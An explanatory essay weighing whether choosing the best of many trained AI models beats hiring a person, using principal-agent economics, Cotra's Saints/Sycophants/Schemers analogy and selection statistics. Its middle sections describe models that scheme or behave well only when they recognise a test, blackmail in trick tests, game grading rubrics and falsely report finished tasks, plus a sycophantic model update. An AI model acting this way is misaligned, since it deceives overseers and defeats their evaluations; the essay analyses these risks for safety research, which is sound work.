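# Choosing among many trained AI models, compared with hiring an employee

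## What a developer chooses among when it chooses a model

A company that builds an AI model makes many versions of it, tests a good number of them and releases one. Hiring looks similar, since an employer tests a handful of applicants and hires one. Employers worry that a person who interviews well may turn out lazy or dishonest, and AI developers similarly worry that a model may behave well in tests and differently in use. The developer seems to have a large advantage, though, because it can always make more models to choose from. How much this helps depends on what the options are and what the developer can find out about each one, and both depend on how a language model is made.

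### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behavior comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights start as random numbers, and an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This happens over an enormous amount of text. Developers often publish a system card with a new model, which is a long report on its abilities and safety. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, says that the text included public web pages up to May 2025, non-public data from third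 parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after an update went wrong, describes this stage. OpenAI begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals may track whether an answer is correct, helpful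 or safe, or whether users like it. The developer shapes the model's behavior by choosing which signals to use and how much each one counts.

### Where the alternatives come from

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it yields one model. The most deliberate way to get a different model is to change the procedure, for instance the mix of data or the balance of reward signals. The variants can share a base model and differ only in post-training, so the developer doesn't have to repeat pretraining.

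Two runs of the same training procedure can produce different models, because each run involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The computer derives these choices from a single number, the seed, so a developer can get a new run by changing only the seed. In post-training, the starting weights are those of the base model, so the seed mainly affects the order of the data and which responses the model produces during reinforcement learning. A developer has at least some idea of what it is changing when it changes the data, but none when it changes the seed, so it has to test the resulting models to find out whether they differ in any way that matters.

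The cheapest alternatives are the copies of a model that a developer regularly saves during a single training run. These copies, called checkpoints (or "snapshots" in Anthropic's vocabulary), cost little more than their storage. But a late checkpoint is an earlier one plus some further training, so ten checkpoints of one run are more like one applicant on ten different dates than ten applicants.

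A candidate is any trained variant or checkpoint that the developer could release. Suppose a developer tries three recipes, runs each with four seeds and keeps five usable checkpoints from every run. It has 60 candidates, but they come from only 12 runs, and a flaw in one recipe could show up in all 20 candidates made with it.

Two products with different names can be the same trained model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, so a developer choosing between them would be choosing between sets of safeguards. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users.

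### Hidden type and hidden action

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. The agent may want something other than what the principal wants. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) sets out a basic version in which the agent chooses an action that affects them both, and the principal has fixed in advance how pay will depend on what the principal can observe. The arrangement becomes a problem only when there is uncertainty and the two parties have unequal information. For example, a landlord who sees a poor harvest can't tell from the crop alone whether the tenant was lazy or the summer was dry. If the harvest depended only on the tenant's work, the landlord could infer the work from it.

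That is a case of hidden action, which insurers call moral hazard. The principal cannot see what the agent does. Arrow's best-known example is the physician, whose patient cannot check whether the treatment was as diligent as it could have been.

The other half of the problem is hidden information, or adverse selection. Some buyers of life insurance are more likely than others to die young, and at least some of them know their own risk better than the insurer does. If everyone pays the same premium, high-risk people buy more cover and low-risk people buy less. Arrow's category also includes things an agent learns on the job, such as a factory manager's knowledge of what the plant could produce. The case that matters for hiring is narrower, and economists usually call it hidden type. The employer cannot see what kind of person is applying, and the applicant was already that kind of person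 before the two met.

Employers lack information both before and after they hire, and so do people who use AI. Kolt (2026), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, points out that job candidates probably know more about their own competence than the employer does, and that the employer may later struggle to tell whether a hire did the work well, because direct monitoring is too expensive and performance metrics can mislead. Similarly, someone who deploys an AI system to act on their behalf has limited information about its abilities beforehand, especially in a new setting, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it reached its goal effectively and ethically. Kolt adds that goals which are hard to turn into a metric before deployment are likely to be hard to measure after it. If that is right, a developer cannot count on monitoring to make up for a weak test, because both will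 tend to be weak for the same goals.

Selection addresses hidden type, meaning the traits of a candidate that an employer can't observe before hiring. Interviewing fifty people instead of five doesn't show the employer what the new hire does when no one is watching. It helps with that only indirectly, to the extent that the right kind of person works honestly without supervision.

In a model, type corresponds to dispositions, meaning how the model tends to act across situations, including untested ones. An aligned model is disposed to act as its developer intends when it matters, and a misaligned model is not. The developer owns every weight and can rerun the model as often as it likes, which is far more access than any employer has to an applicant. But it cannot reliably read dispositions off billions of numbers, so it has to infer them, largely from behavior. Unlike Arrow's insurance buyers,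 who know their own risk, a model may not know the dispositions that are hidden from its developer.

### How a developer decides on a release

Throughout the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several checkpoints that had gone through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" versions without the safeguards and harmlessness training, and the final release candidate. The helpful-only versions are useful for measuring dangerous abilities, because a model that declines to discuss pathogens would score badly on a test of pathogen knowledge even if it knew the answers. Anthropic ran each checkpoint more than once on tests that asked the model to carry out a task as an agent.

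The checkpoints had different strengths. Some did better on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, others on hacking or autonomous work. An employer who saw that pattern among applicants would hire the one strongest in the skills the job required. Anthropic instead compiled the highest scores achieved by any checkpoint into its final assessment of capabilities, as a deliberately conservative estimate of how dangerous the model might be. Many of the published results on dangerous capabilities therefore come from whichever checkpoint scored highest, which may not be the one customers use.

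The formal decision that followed was about which safeguards the model required. Specialist teams wrote up their findings, another team criticized them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then settled on AI Safety Level 3 under Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic based the decision partly on "the capabilities of the production release candidates", and the plural suggests that more than one version may have been in line for release at some point. The account of the decision does not mention seeds or explain how many candidates there were, how they differed or how Anthropic chose between them.

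Two months later Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested that it would be very capable, and for the first time the company arranged a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the version passed and went into internal use on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic limited access to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Anthropic did reject the model for general release, but no rival candidate took its place. The decision is also a poor example of screening out bad dispositions, because Anthropic withheld the model largely for its capabilities and considered it its best-aligned model to date on essentially every measure it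 had.

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Anthropic's evaluations and outside testing, but that description does not explain why Anthropic chose the final checkpoint. (Version 5.2 followed in November, with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) Anthropic again explains that it takes checkpoints at various points in training, and that results come from the final ones unless it says otherwise. Outside evaluators test different iterations, with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and their findings feed into the launch decision. As part of an assessment of the model's welfare, Anthropic also interviewed checkpoints at regular intervals during post-training, asking each the same 41 questions about matters such as its values and the conditions of its training. The answers settled early and stayed stable.

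OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update describes something closer to a choice between models, in this case the new version of GPT-4o and the one already in service. OpenAI had tested many adjustments to post-training separately and then combined them into a single model, so much of the selection was among adjustments. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the combined model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests that informed the launch decision specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns. It finished the rollout on April 25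 and began returning to the earlier version three days later.

None of these accounts shows a developer choosing which model to release from several finished models trained in separate runs. They don't rule it out, either. Comparing runs would be ordinary engineering, and a developer could do a lot of it without mentioning it in a safety report. A developer could train dozens of models and release the best behaved, but the public record here does not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic does this.

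### Choosing a model and reinforcing one

Reinforcement learning is also a kind of selection, since it favors some responses over others according to a score. It is easy to confuse this with choosing among trained models, and that mistake undermines the argument about hiring.

A developer choosing among n finished models has n sets of weights, θ₁ to θₙ. It tests each model, gives it a score S(θᵢ), and releases the one with the highest score. Testing does not change the weights, so the released model has the same dispositions it had before.

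In reinforcement learning there is one model, and the score changes it. The model receives a prompt x and produces a response y, to which it had assigned the probability p(y|x). The response earns a reward r, which in a simple version counts how far it did better or worse than average. The algorithm then updates the weights:

θ_new = θ + η · r · ∇ log p(y|x)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and the last term is the direction to move the weights to make that response more probable. Each step moves the weights in that direction if the response was good and in the opposite direction if it was bad. After many steps, the developer has a model that the scoring helped to produce and that was not in any pool at the start.

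Some cases fall in between. A developer might see a candidate model fail a test, adjust the reward signals and train again. The test result then influences the next model through the developer's decision, even though no weight update used the test. A test therefore counts as held-out only if the developer does not use its results to train the model or adjust the training.

A developer can use the same test questions to select a model or to train one. After the failed update, OpenAI committed to making sycophancy tests part of its deployment process and to letting behavioral problems block a launch, so it would be using the tests to reject models. If it also used the questions as a reward signal, a pass would be weaker evidence that the model's dispositions had improved, because training would have pushed it toward passing either way.

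## The comparison with hiring and the argument built on it

Suppose a developer keeps its tests out of training and uses them only to pick which model to release. It then looks much better placed than an employer, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. A developer can produce many candidates.
2. The candidates differ in disposition.
3. Tests reveal the difference.
4. Choosing on the tests does not itself spoil them.
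5. So the released model should be more trustworthy than an employee picked from a small pool.

This argument is a reconstruction, since people who compare AI with hiring usually accept or attack one step at a time. Hardly anyone disputes that a developer can produce many candidates. If they all have the same dispositions, the developer might as well release the first one. If they differ but the tests don't detect how, the developer is choosing at random. Premise 4 is about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted to measure once they optimize for it. A developer that always picks the top scorer may get a model that is good at little besides the test.

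The conclusion also depends on the base rate, which the premises leave out. This is the share of aligned models among the candidates before any testing. If it is far lower than the share of honest people among job applicants, the best of many models could still be a riskier choice than an ordinary employee. A larger pool makes up for some of this difference, and how much depends on how good the tests are.

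### Rich children and their advisers

Much of the comparison's history involves examples about rich children. The economist Robin Hanson used one to argue against Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people gradually lose control of society. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child is better off if the available agents become smarter and more capable. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, yet their models tend to produce modest losses for the principal, the person the agents work for.

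Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including when they are unique and when they can easily coordinate. Uniqueness is less of a problem with trained models, because a developer can replace any copy with another. But coordination may be a serious problem, since copies of one model would tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, even without communicating.

Stuart Armstrong replied with historical examples of child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*. One was Edward V of England, whose "protector", Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. A commenter pointed out that the relevant question is whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adult rulers did, which a few examples can't settle. Edward also didn't choose Richard from several candidates, so although his case shows what a weak principal can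 lose, it is poor evidence about how much a choice of agents would have helped.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked at competition among agents more directly in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They quote an economics paper on how an auction could keep agency rents down. An agency rent is the extra benefit an agent gets because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, such as full pay for half a day's work. If several agents are otherwise identical, the principal can use the auction to pick the one with the smallest incentive problem. For example, if five fund managers are equally skilled but one needs only a small bonus to stay honest, that manager can underbid the others, and the client pays less for the same work.

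Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition might be stronger between AI agents than between people, because it is easy to copy an AI and hard to move skills from one brain to another. This supports premise 1, but not premise 2, that candidates differ in disposition. The auction works because the managers are equally skilled but differ in how tempted they are to cheat, whereas two copies of the same weights are identical in both respects. To have a real choice, the developer needs models from different training runs, and even those might not differ in the right way.

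An auction also relies on bids that cost the bidder something, since a manager who bids low has to live on less. Carlier and Davidson expect AIs will probably not receive a wage, though they think computing power could take its place in the economists' models. A developer choosing a model today has only test scores to go on, and a model gives up nothing by scoring high.

Carlier and Davidson don't think the economics settles much about AI risk in either direction. After a long search that included asking specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In most models, the principal also knows every action the agent could take. So Hanson's point about smart agents comes mainly from models in which the principal is just as smart and can't be taken by surprise. Premise 3 is therefore untested for the case people worry about,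 where the candidate is more capable than whoever designs the tests. At the time, Carlier and Davidson knew of no work on rents that AI agents might extract. Economists have since begun to write about AI agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), for example, discusses systems that carry out complex plans and enter into transactions of their own.

### The eight-year-old heir

The best-known version comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, manage the money and make the decisions a parent would make, such as choosing a school. The child has no résumés or reference checks to go on, only an interview or work trial that the child comes up with. Because the child is so rich, a great many people apply.

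Some applicants are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to please the child in the short term, or to follow instructions to the letter, whatever happens later. Schemers want the company for their own purposes and will behave well until they have it. (A schemer, in the sense used for AI, is a misaligned model that behaves well under test in order to get into use and pursue its own goals later.)

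Cotra goes through three ways to choose:

- The child could ask each applicant to explain a strategy, but an eight-year-old can't tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good.
- The child could hire whoever makes decisions most like the child's own. That might well produce a Sycophant who runs a trillion-dollar company the way an eight-year-old would, or a Schemer who is pretending to.
- Several adults could each run things for a while, and the child could keep the one who earned the most money or made the child happiest. Sycophants and Schemers can do well on this too.

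The child has plenty of applicants, and they differ enormously in what they want, so premises 1 and 2 hold. The problem is premise 3, that tests reveal these differences. Interviewing another thousand people wouldn't help much, because the child would be no better at telling a Saint from a Schemer.

It is less clear how far this applies to choosing among trained models, because Cotra compares hiring to training. In her account, training searches a huge space of possible models and finds one that performs well, so most of her "applicants" are models that training could have produced but didn't, and developers never get to test them. The trial period is the part of her comparison closest to testing several finished models and keeping one.

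This affects premise 4, that choosing models by their test results doesn't make the tests less reliable. Cotra describes people who notice that a Sycophant model has done something bad and give the behavior a low rating. They can't easily tell whether training on that rating taught the model to be honest or to hide its bad behavior. But this problem doesn't arise when a developer rejects a finished model for bad behavior, because rejecting a model doesn't train it.

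The analogy is also about very powerful models, and Cotra calls it imperfect. An eight-year-old is worse than every applicant at almost everything relevant to the job, whereas a developer's staff can still check much of what a model does, though how much will change as models improve. Cotra also reports an objection from people who are optimistic about alignment, that advanced models may not have long-term goals and may act more like tools or out of something like habit. In that case it is misleading to sort them into Saints, Sycophants and Schemers, and the developer's problem is closer to checking a product for defects than to judging an applicant's motives.

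The optimists and pessimists in Cotra's account also disagree about the base rate. Optimists tend to think that the well-performing model that is easiest for training to find is roughly a Saint. They would expect a model rewarded for honest answers to questions people can check to also be honest on questions people can't check. Pessimists tend to think that the easiest model to find is a Schemer. If the pessimists are right, the developer is choosing from a pool of mostly Schemers, and if Schemers can pass the developer's test, most of the models that pass will be Schemers.

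### The applicants who heard about the tests

Rohin Shah discussed the comparison more recently on *rohinmshah's Shortform*, his page of short posts, around the time of Google's Gemini 3 model. Shah leads work at Google DeepMind on the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He objected to the common claim that every AI company's safety plan is to have AIs do the safety research. He thinks of using AI for research much as he thinks of hiring. There is a lot of work to do, and competent people help, including people more competent than he is. A hire may be disruptive, or may produce work that looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it. Shah thinks these risks are more severe with AI, but that the comparison still holds.

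The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he was exploring the analogy rather than disagreeing, answered with a story. A growing nonprofit hires workers who think fifty times faster than anyone else, and each hire comes with ten thousand copies. The workers belong to a large family that names all its children Claude. Recruiters give them trick tests. In one, an applicant believes that it already has the job and will soon lose it unless it blackmails a colleague. The applicants often fail, and the nonprofit hires them anyway, reasoning that the test wasn't real life.

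New applicants then hear about the tests and know when they are being tested, which might make them behave better in the tests than they would at work. The employer reassures itself that the earlier applicants misbehaved only because they thought the test called for it. Kokotajlo vaguely recalls employees of AI companies saying something similar about real models. Both possibilities weaken premise 3, because if applicants act differently once they recognize a test, neither a pass nor a fail shows how they would do the job.

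After the hiring in the story, the workers knowingly mislead their managers about 2% of the time, by Kokotajlo's rough estimate, for instance by saying they finished a task when they didn't. Sometimes they find the rubric for grading their work and write something that meets it without solving the problem. The personnel department adds tests for flattery and loyalty, and scores rise until the newest sibling has the highest ever. By now some of the Claudes work in personnel and help run the hiring. The founder's friends don't think the current workers are plotting anything, but they are still worried because they expect that later, much smarter ones will.

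The rising scores are a problem for premise 4 because they could mean either that the workers are getting better or that the hiring process is getting better at finding workers who suit the tests. A developer that drops every candidate it catches misbehaving keeps the ones that behave and also the ones it didn't catch. *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a satire on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, has a cruder and harsher version of this fault. In it, demons keep humans as slaves, and one demon is sure that new problems will go away if the demons beat the copies that showed them.

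Kokotajlo's employer also never turns anyone down. The workers are fast and useful, so the employer finds a reason to hire them anyway after each bad result. Choosing among candidates protects the developer only if it is willing to reject one that is otherwise very good, and sometimes all of them, but none of the premises includes this condition.

The replies mostly defended the AIs by criticizing people. One commenter said that human employees have long-term goals unrelated to the organization, such as getting promoted or protecting a department's budget, while Claude mostly seems to lack such goals outside a few contrived scenarios. The commenter also said that a developer can read Claude's thoughts far better than a manager can read an employee's. Kokotajlo agreed that people are more likely to have long-term goals than models trained on short tasks. He didn't accept that anyone can read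 Claude's mind, but granted that developers have somewhat better access to its real thoughts than employers have to a person's. Another point in the thread was that the difference in goals may not last, because a model that takes on larger coding projects will have to think further ahead, if only to avoid leaving a mess for whoever works on the code next.

Another commenter thought Kokotajlo was greatly overestimating ordinary employees. The commenter argued that people fail trick tests too, citing the Milgram experiment, in which volunteers obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. The commenter also said that job candidates prepare for interviews, senior staff flatter the boss, and employees mislead their managers but are better than AIs at not getting caught. Employers have partial solutions to these problems, and the commenter expected developers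 to do much better because they have many more ways to shape and control an AI. Kokotajlo replied that a human employee who behaved like Claude would have been fired by now. He added that things aren't fine with humans either, since nonprofits often drift from their original mission as they grow.

These replies support step 5, because if the typical employee is less honest than people like to think, a model can be more trustworthy than that employee without being especially trustworthy. They support premise 3 much less. The commenter who was most critical of human employees also said that the evidence so far shouldn't make anyone feel much better about scheming, because the AIs are not yet capable enough for their good behavior to count for much. The commenter and Kokotajlo seem to agree on this narrow point.

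Holden Karnofsky had raised a similar worry in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He compared studying AIs that are too weak to deceive anyone with studying human medicine using only lab mice. The comparison fits a little less well now, because the blackmail and cheating in Kokotajlo's story are based on the behavior of real models, which researchers can study directly. But it still applies to anything models can't do yet.

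### What a developer can do that an employer can't

An applicant who sits through fifty interviews gets tired, and by the tenth has a fair idea of what the employer wants to hear. A developer can instead give fifty copies of a model one test each at the same time, so no copy learns anything from the other tests.

The developer can also run the same test again from the same starting point. Suppose it wants to know whether a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. It can run a task a thousand times with a line about monitoring in the instructions and a thousand times without, and any large difference must come from that line. No employer can do this with a person, who will remember the first attempt. Repetition also turns up rare behavior. If a model does something alarming once in a thousand runs, ten thousand runs will show it about ten times, while a single interview would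 almost certainly miss it. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

Even skeptics of the optimists' case accept that developers have advantages of this general kind. In a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, the researcher Sam Marks set out where he agreed and disagreed with the optimists. He agreed that developers have several advantages in aligning neural networks that they don't have with humans.

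But *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* describes a limit to these advantages. If a model is smart enough and its goals differ enough from its developers' goals, the developers won't be able to convince it that a simulation is the real world and that it can now take over. Being able to read and edit the weights doesn't fix this while nobody understands how the model thinks. If the model recognizes a test, running it ten thousand times only shows more precisely how the model behaves during tests.

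Turning down a model is easy in most respects. It can't sue, and the developer owes it no severance pay. One of Kokotajlo's critics likewise said that firing an AI is legally trivial, while firing a person is harder. The developer loses the money it spent on training and perhaps some time relative to its competitors. These losses are small if it rejects one checkpoint out of forty, but large if every candidate from an expensive run has the same fault.

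Employers have the advantage of being able to check references. A former manager can describe how an applicant worked for three years, mostly when the applicant wasn't trying to impress anyone. A new model has no former manager, and testing by outside evaluators amounts to another interview. Its developer can let staff use it before the public does, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which is more like a probationary period. The previous model in the same family may have a long record with customers, but relying on that record is like hiring someone based on a sibling's job performance.

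The decision also covers far more work. A developer chooses one model, which then does the work of thousands of people. An employer would choose a person for each job, and some of the good hires may notice the bad ones. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined a future with one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counted that as roughly ten minds in charge of almost everything. A participant in the Shortform thread thought that the ten thousand copies changed less than this suggests, because the chief executive of Google is already in a similar position. That seems right about the difficulty of supervising so many workers, but Google's employees don't all share one set of dispositions, so misjudging one of them doesn't mean misjudging them all.

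### When one method produces every applicant

Job applicants come from different families, schools and previous employers, and the company interviewing them didn't shape their backgrounds. An AI developer made all its candidate models, usually by closely related methods. If something in the method gives one model a bad disposition, it may do the same to all of them. This is mainly an objection to premise 2, that the candidates differ.

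An example that Cotra uses for another purpose shows how this could happen. She invents an object called a thneeb and shows the reader several, all red and all the same shape. She then asks which of two new objects is a thneeb, one with the same shape in another color or a red one with a different shape. Most people go by shape. Researchers have found that neural networks usually go by color, for reasons that aren't well understood, so a network trained on red thneebs would probably pick the red object. Going by color would give it a perfect score on its training images, so nothing in training would push it to use shape instead.

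Now suppose the developer trains the network fifty times with different seeds. If color really is easier to learn, it will probably get fifty networks that look for red, or close to it. Picking the best of them achieves nothing. More generally, if there is a one-in-five chance that a method gives every candidate the same flaw, the developer still has a one-in-five chance of ending up with that flaw whether it trains ten models or ten thousand. (The one in five is made up.)

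People can share faults too. If flattering the boss is as common among senior staff as Kokotajlo's critic says, an employer can interview many executives from very different backgrounds and still hire a flatterer. The difference between people and models here is one of degree, and a developer can reduce it by varying its data, its reward signals or even its base model. There is some evidence that models can differ as agents. A comment under Hanson's post summarizes *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), which put OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in conflicts of interest with a principal. Agents built on both models overrode the principal's objectives in a simple shopping task, but GPT-3.5 adapted more to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier alignment. However, two generations of model would be expected to differ more than two runs of one training recipe,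 and even these two both overrode the principal.

A shared flaw is especially likely to get past the tests, because the people who design the training often design the tests too, or at least work with the people who do. If nobody thinks of a blue thneeb, there won't be one in the training data or in the test. OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy in a similar way. If the company had trained twenty versions with the same reward signals and picked the top scorer on the same tests, it might well still have released a sycophantic model.

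One advantage of a common origin is that shared flaws can be easier to find. An employer who finds out that an applicant lies learns very little about the next applicant, but a developer that shows its fifty networks a blue thneeb may discover in an afternoon what is wrong with all of them. Choosing a different network won't fix the problem, so the developer has to change the training data and start again.

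## How much a larger pool of candidates is worth

If the candidates do differ in disposition and the developer has a test that partly reveals how, testing more of them and taking the top scorer should give a better model. We can calculate how much better, at least if quality and test scores both follow the normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights fairly well.

### Picking the top scorer

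Quality here means whatever the developer wants but can't observe directly, such as how reliably a model acts as intended. It is expressed in standard deviations, with the average candidate at zero. About two-thirds of candidates fall between −1 and 1, and about one in 44 is above 2. Test scores use the same kind of scale.

The test's validity, written r, is the correlation between score and quality. It is 1 if the scores track quality perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. A candidate with score s has an expected quality of r × s, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. If r is 0.5, a model that scores two standard deviations above average is expected to be only one standard deviation better than average.

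The remaining ingredient is the score that the best of n candidates can expect to get, e(n), which statisticians call the expected maximum of n draws. The released model then has an expected quality of

r × e(n)

There is no simple exact formula for e(n). *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page with code and a lookup table, gives 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 3.24 for a thousand. The formula depends on n only through ln(ln n), so it grows slowly as the pool gets larger.

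| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected quality if r = 0.3 | Expected quality if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 1.46 | 2.92 |

The two validities are assumed for illustration. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain, as does doubling the test's validity with only 10 candidates. That seems like a strong case for spending money on better tests before spending it on more models, although nobody knows how to double the validity of an alignment test, while anyone with enough computing power can train more models.

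The same arithmetic applies when fertility clinics choose among embryos by genetic score. According to *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), the gain rises very slowly with the number of embryos and faster with the accuracy of the score. The average gain in height would be about 2.5 cm. The researchers also studied existing families with ten children on average. The child with the top genetic score for height grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of these families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, compared with about one in ten expected by chance.

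### The Taylor-Russell tables

Employers usually want to know how many of the people they hire will be any good, which an average gain doesn't show. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell of the Western Electric Company published tables for working this out. They thought their colleagues were too pessimistic about hiring tests, whose validity typically ran from 0.20 to 0.50. A correlation of 0.50 was only 13% as good as a perfect one by a standard measure of the time. *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (Taylor and Russell, 1939) argues that such a test can be far more useful than that if the employer can be picky.

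Each applicant can be drawn as a dot on a chart, with the test score along the bottom and job performance up the side. A horizontal line separates satisfactory workers from unsatisfactory ones, and a vertical line separates the applicants the employer accepts from those it turns away. The tables give the share of accepted applicants whose dots lie above the horizontal line. To look up that share, the employer needs the base rate, the validity of the test and the share of applicants it will accept. If half of all applicants would be satisfactory and the validity is 0.50, 74% of the best-scoring 30% will be satisfactory, and 84% of the best-scoring 10%.

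A developer might have a much lower base rate. Suppose that one candidate in ten is aligned, again with a validity of 0.50. The row for that case reads:

| Share of candidates accepted | Share of those accepted that are aligned |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 39% |

Of 1,000 candidates, 100 would be aligned. The top 50 scorers would include about 20 aligned models and 30 misaligned ones, and the developer would discard the other 80 aligned models. If the developer improved the test's validity to 0.75 and still took the top 5%, the aligned share would rise from 39% to 64%.

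The tables stop at 5%, but a developer releases only one model. Under the same assumptions, including a base rate of 10%, the top scorer has about a 29% chance of being aligned if it was the best of ten, 49% if it was the best of 100, and 65% if it was the best of 1,000. That last figure, reached with a large pool and a mediocre test, is the most encouraging result for the hiring argument. But an employer's higher base rate helps more than the developer's 990 extra candidates. If an employer had ten applicants, half of them satisfactory, and a test of the same validity, its top scorer would have about an 80% chance of being satisfactory.

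Taylor and Russell took the base rate from the company's current staff, whom managers had watched work for years, and assumed that applicants resembled the staff. To do the same, a developer would need to know how many of its past models were aligned. A developer that could tell this would have little need for the table.

### Candidates with the same flaws

These figures assume that the candidates are independent of one another, but models trained by similar methods tend to be similar. Chen and Li point out in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) that checkpoints adapted from one base model often succeed or fail together on the same prompts, even when their seeds, data order or training settings differ.

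To include this in the arithmetic, split each candidate's quality into a part G that all the candidates share and a part Uᵢ that belongs to candidate i alone:

Qᵢ = √ρ × G + √(1 − ρ) × Uᵢ

Here ρ is the share of the variance in quality that is common to all of them. Choosing among the candidates can't change G, because whichever one the developer picks comes with the same G. Only the second part is left to select on, and the expected quality of the winner becomes

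r × √(1 − ρ) × e(n)

This applies a general result from Owen and Steck's *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1962), which shows how to get the averages for equally correlated draws from those for independent ones.

Suppose 90% of the variance is shared among siblings. The square root of the remaining tenth is about 0.32, so the gain shrinks by more than two-thirds. Before multiplying by validity, the best of 1,000 siblings is worth about 1.02 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten unrelated applicants. Four unrelated applicants would do as well as the thousand siblings, and matching ten would take about a million siblings.

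The 90% is an assumption, and researchers have only partly measured how much trained models differ. The reduction is smaller for human siblings. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* puts the genetic variance among full siblings at roughly half that among unrelated people, which would leave about 71% of the gain.

Similarity among candidates also lowers the test's validity. A kitchen scale that is off by a few grams can rank melons by weight, but it will do badly with grapes. Suppose the test has a validity of 0.50 among unrelated candidates, which means its noise has three times the variance of their quality. If the candidates are so similar that the variance of their quality falls to a tenth, while the noise stays the same, the noise has thirty times the variance of quality, and validity drops to about 0.18. The expected gain from 1,000 siblings is then 0.18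 × 1.02, or about 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 from ten unrelated applicants given the same test.

In the earlier example, where one candidate in ten was aligned, choosing the best of 1,000 unrelated models gave a 65% chance of an aligned one. If the models share 90% of their variance, this falls to about 22% if the validity stays at 0.50, and to about 14% if the validity drops to 0.18, compared with 10% for a single model chosen at random.

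That calculation is slightly too pessimistic. If every candidate takes the same test and the questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change. Similar models share more of this luck than unrelated ones. If the siblings in the example shared half their noise, the validity would be 0.25 instead of 0.18.

A developer can reduce both losses. Running each model through many more test scenarios reduces the random part of the noise, and here the developer has a real advantage over an employer because copies of a model cost little to run. The developer can also vary its training methods. Suppose it trains the 1,000 candidates with ten recipes, 100 candidates each, and the recipes differ from one another as much as unrelated applicants do. Picking the best recipe and then the best model within it would be worth about 2.25 standard deviations before multiplying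 by validity, more than twice as much as picking from 1,000 models trained with one recipe. Ten recipes that different may not exist, particularly if they all start from the same base model.

### Why the winner is worse than its score

The top scorer probably ranked first partly because it was good and partly because it was lucky, and the luck won't carry over to the next time. This is regression to the mean. People usually call it the winner's curse when they choose the option with the highest estimate and it turns out worse than estimated.

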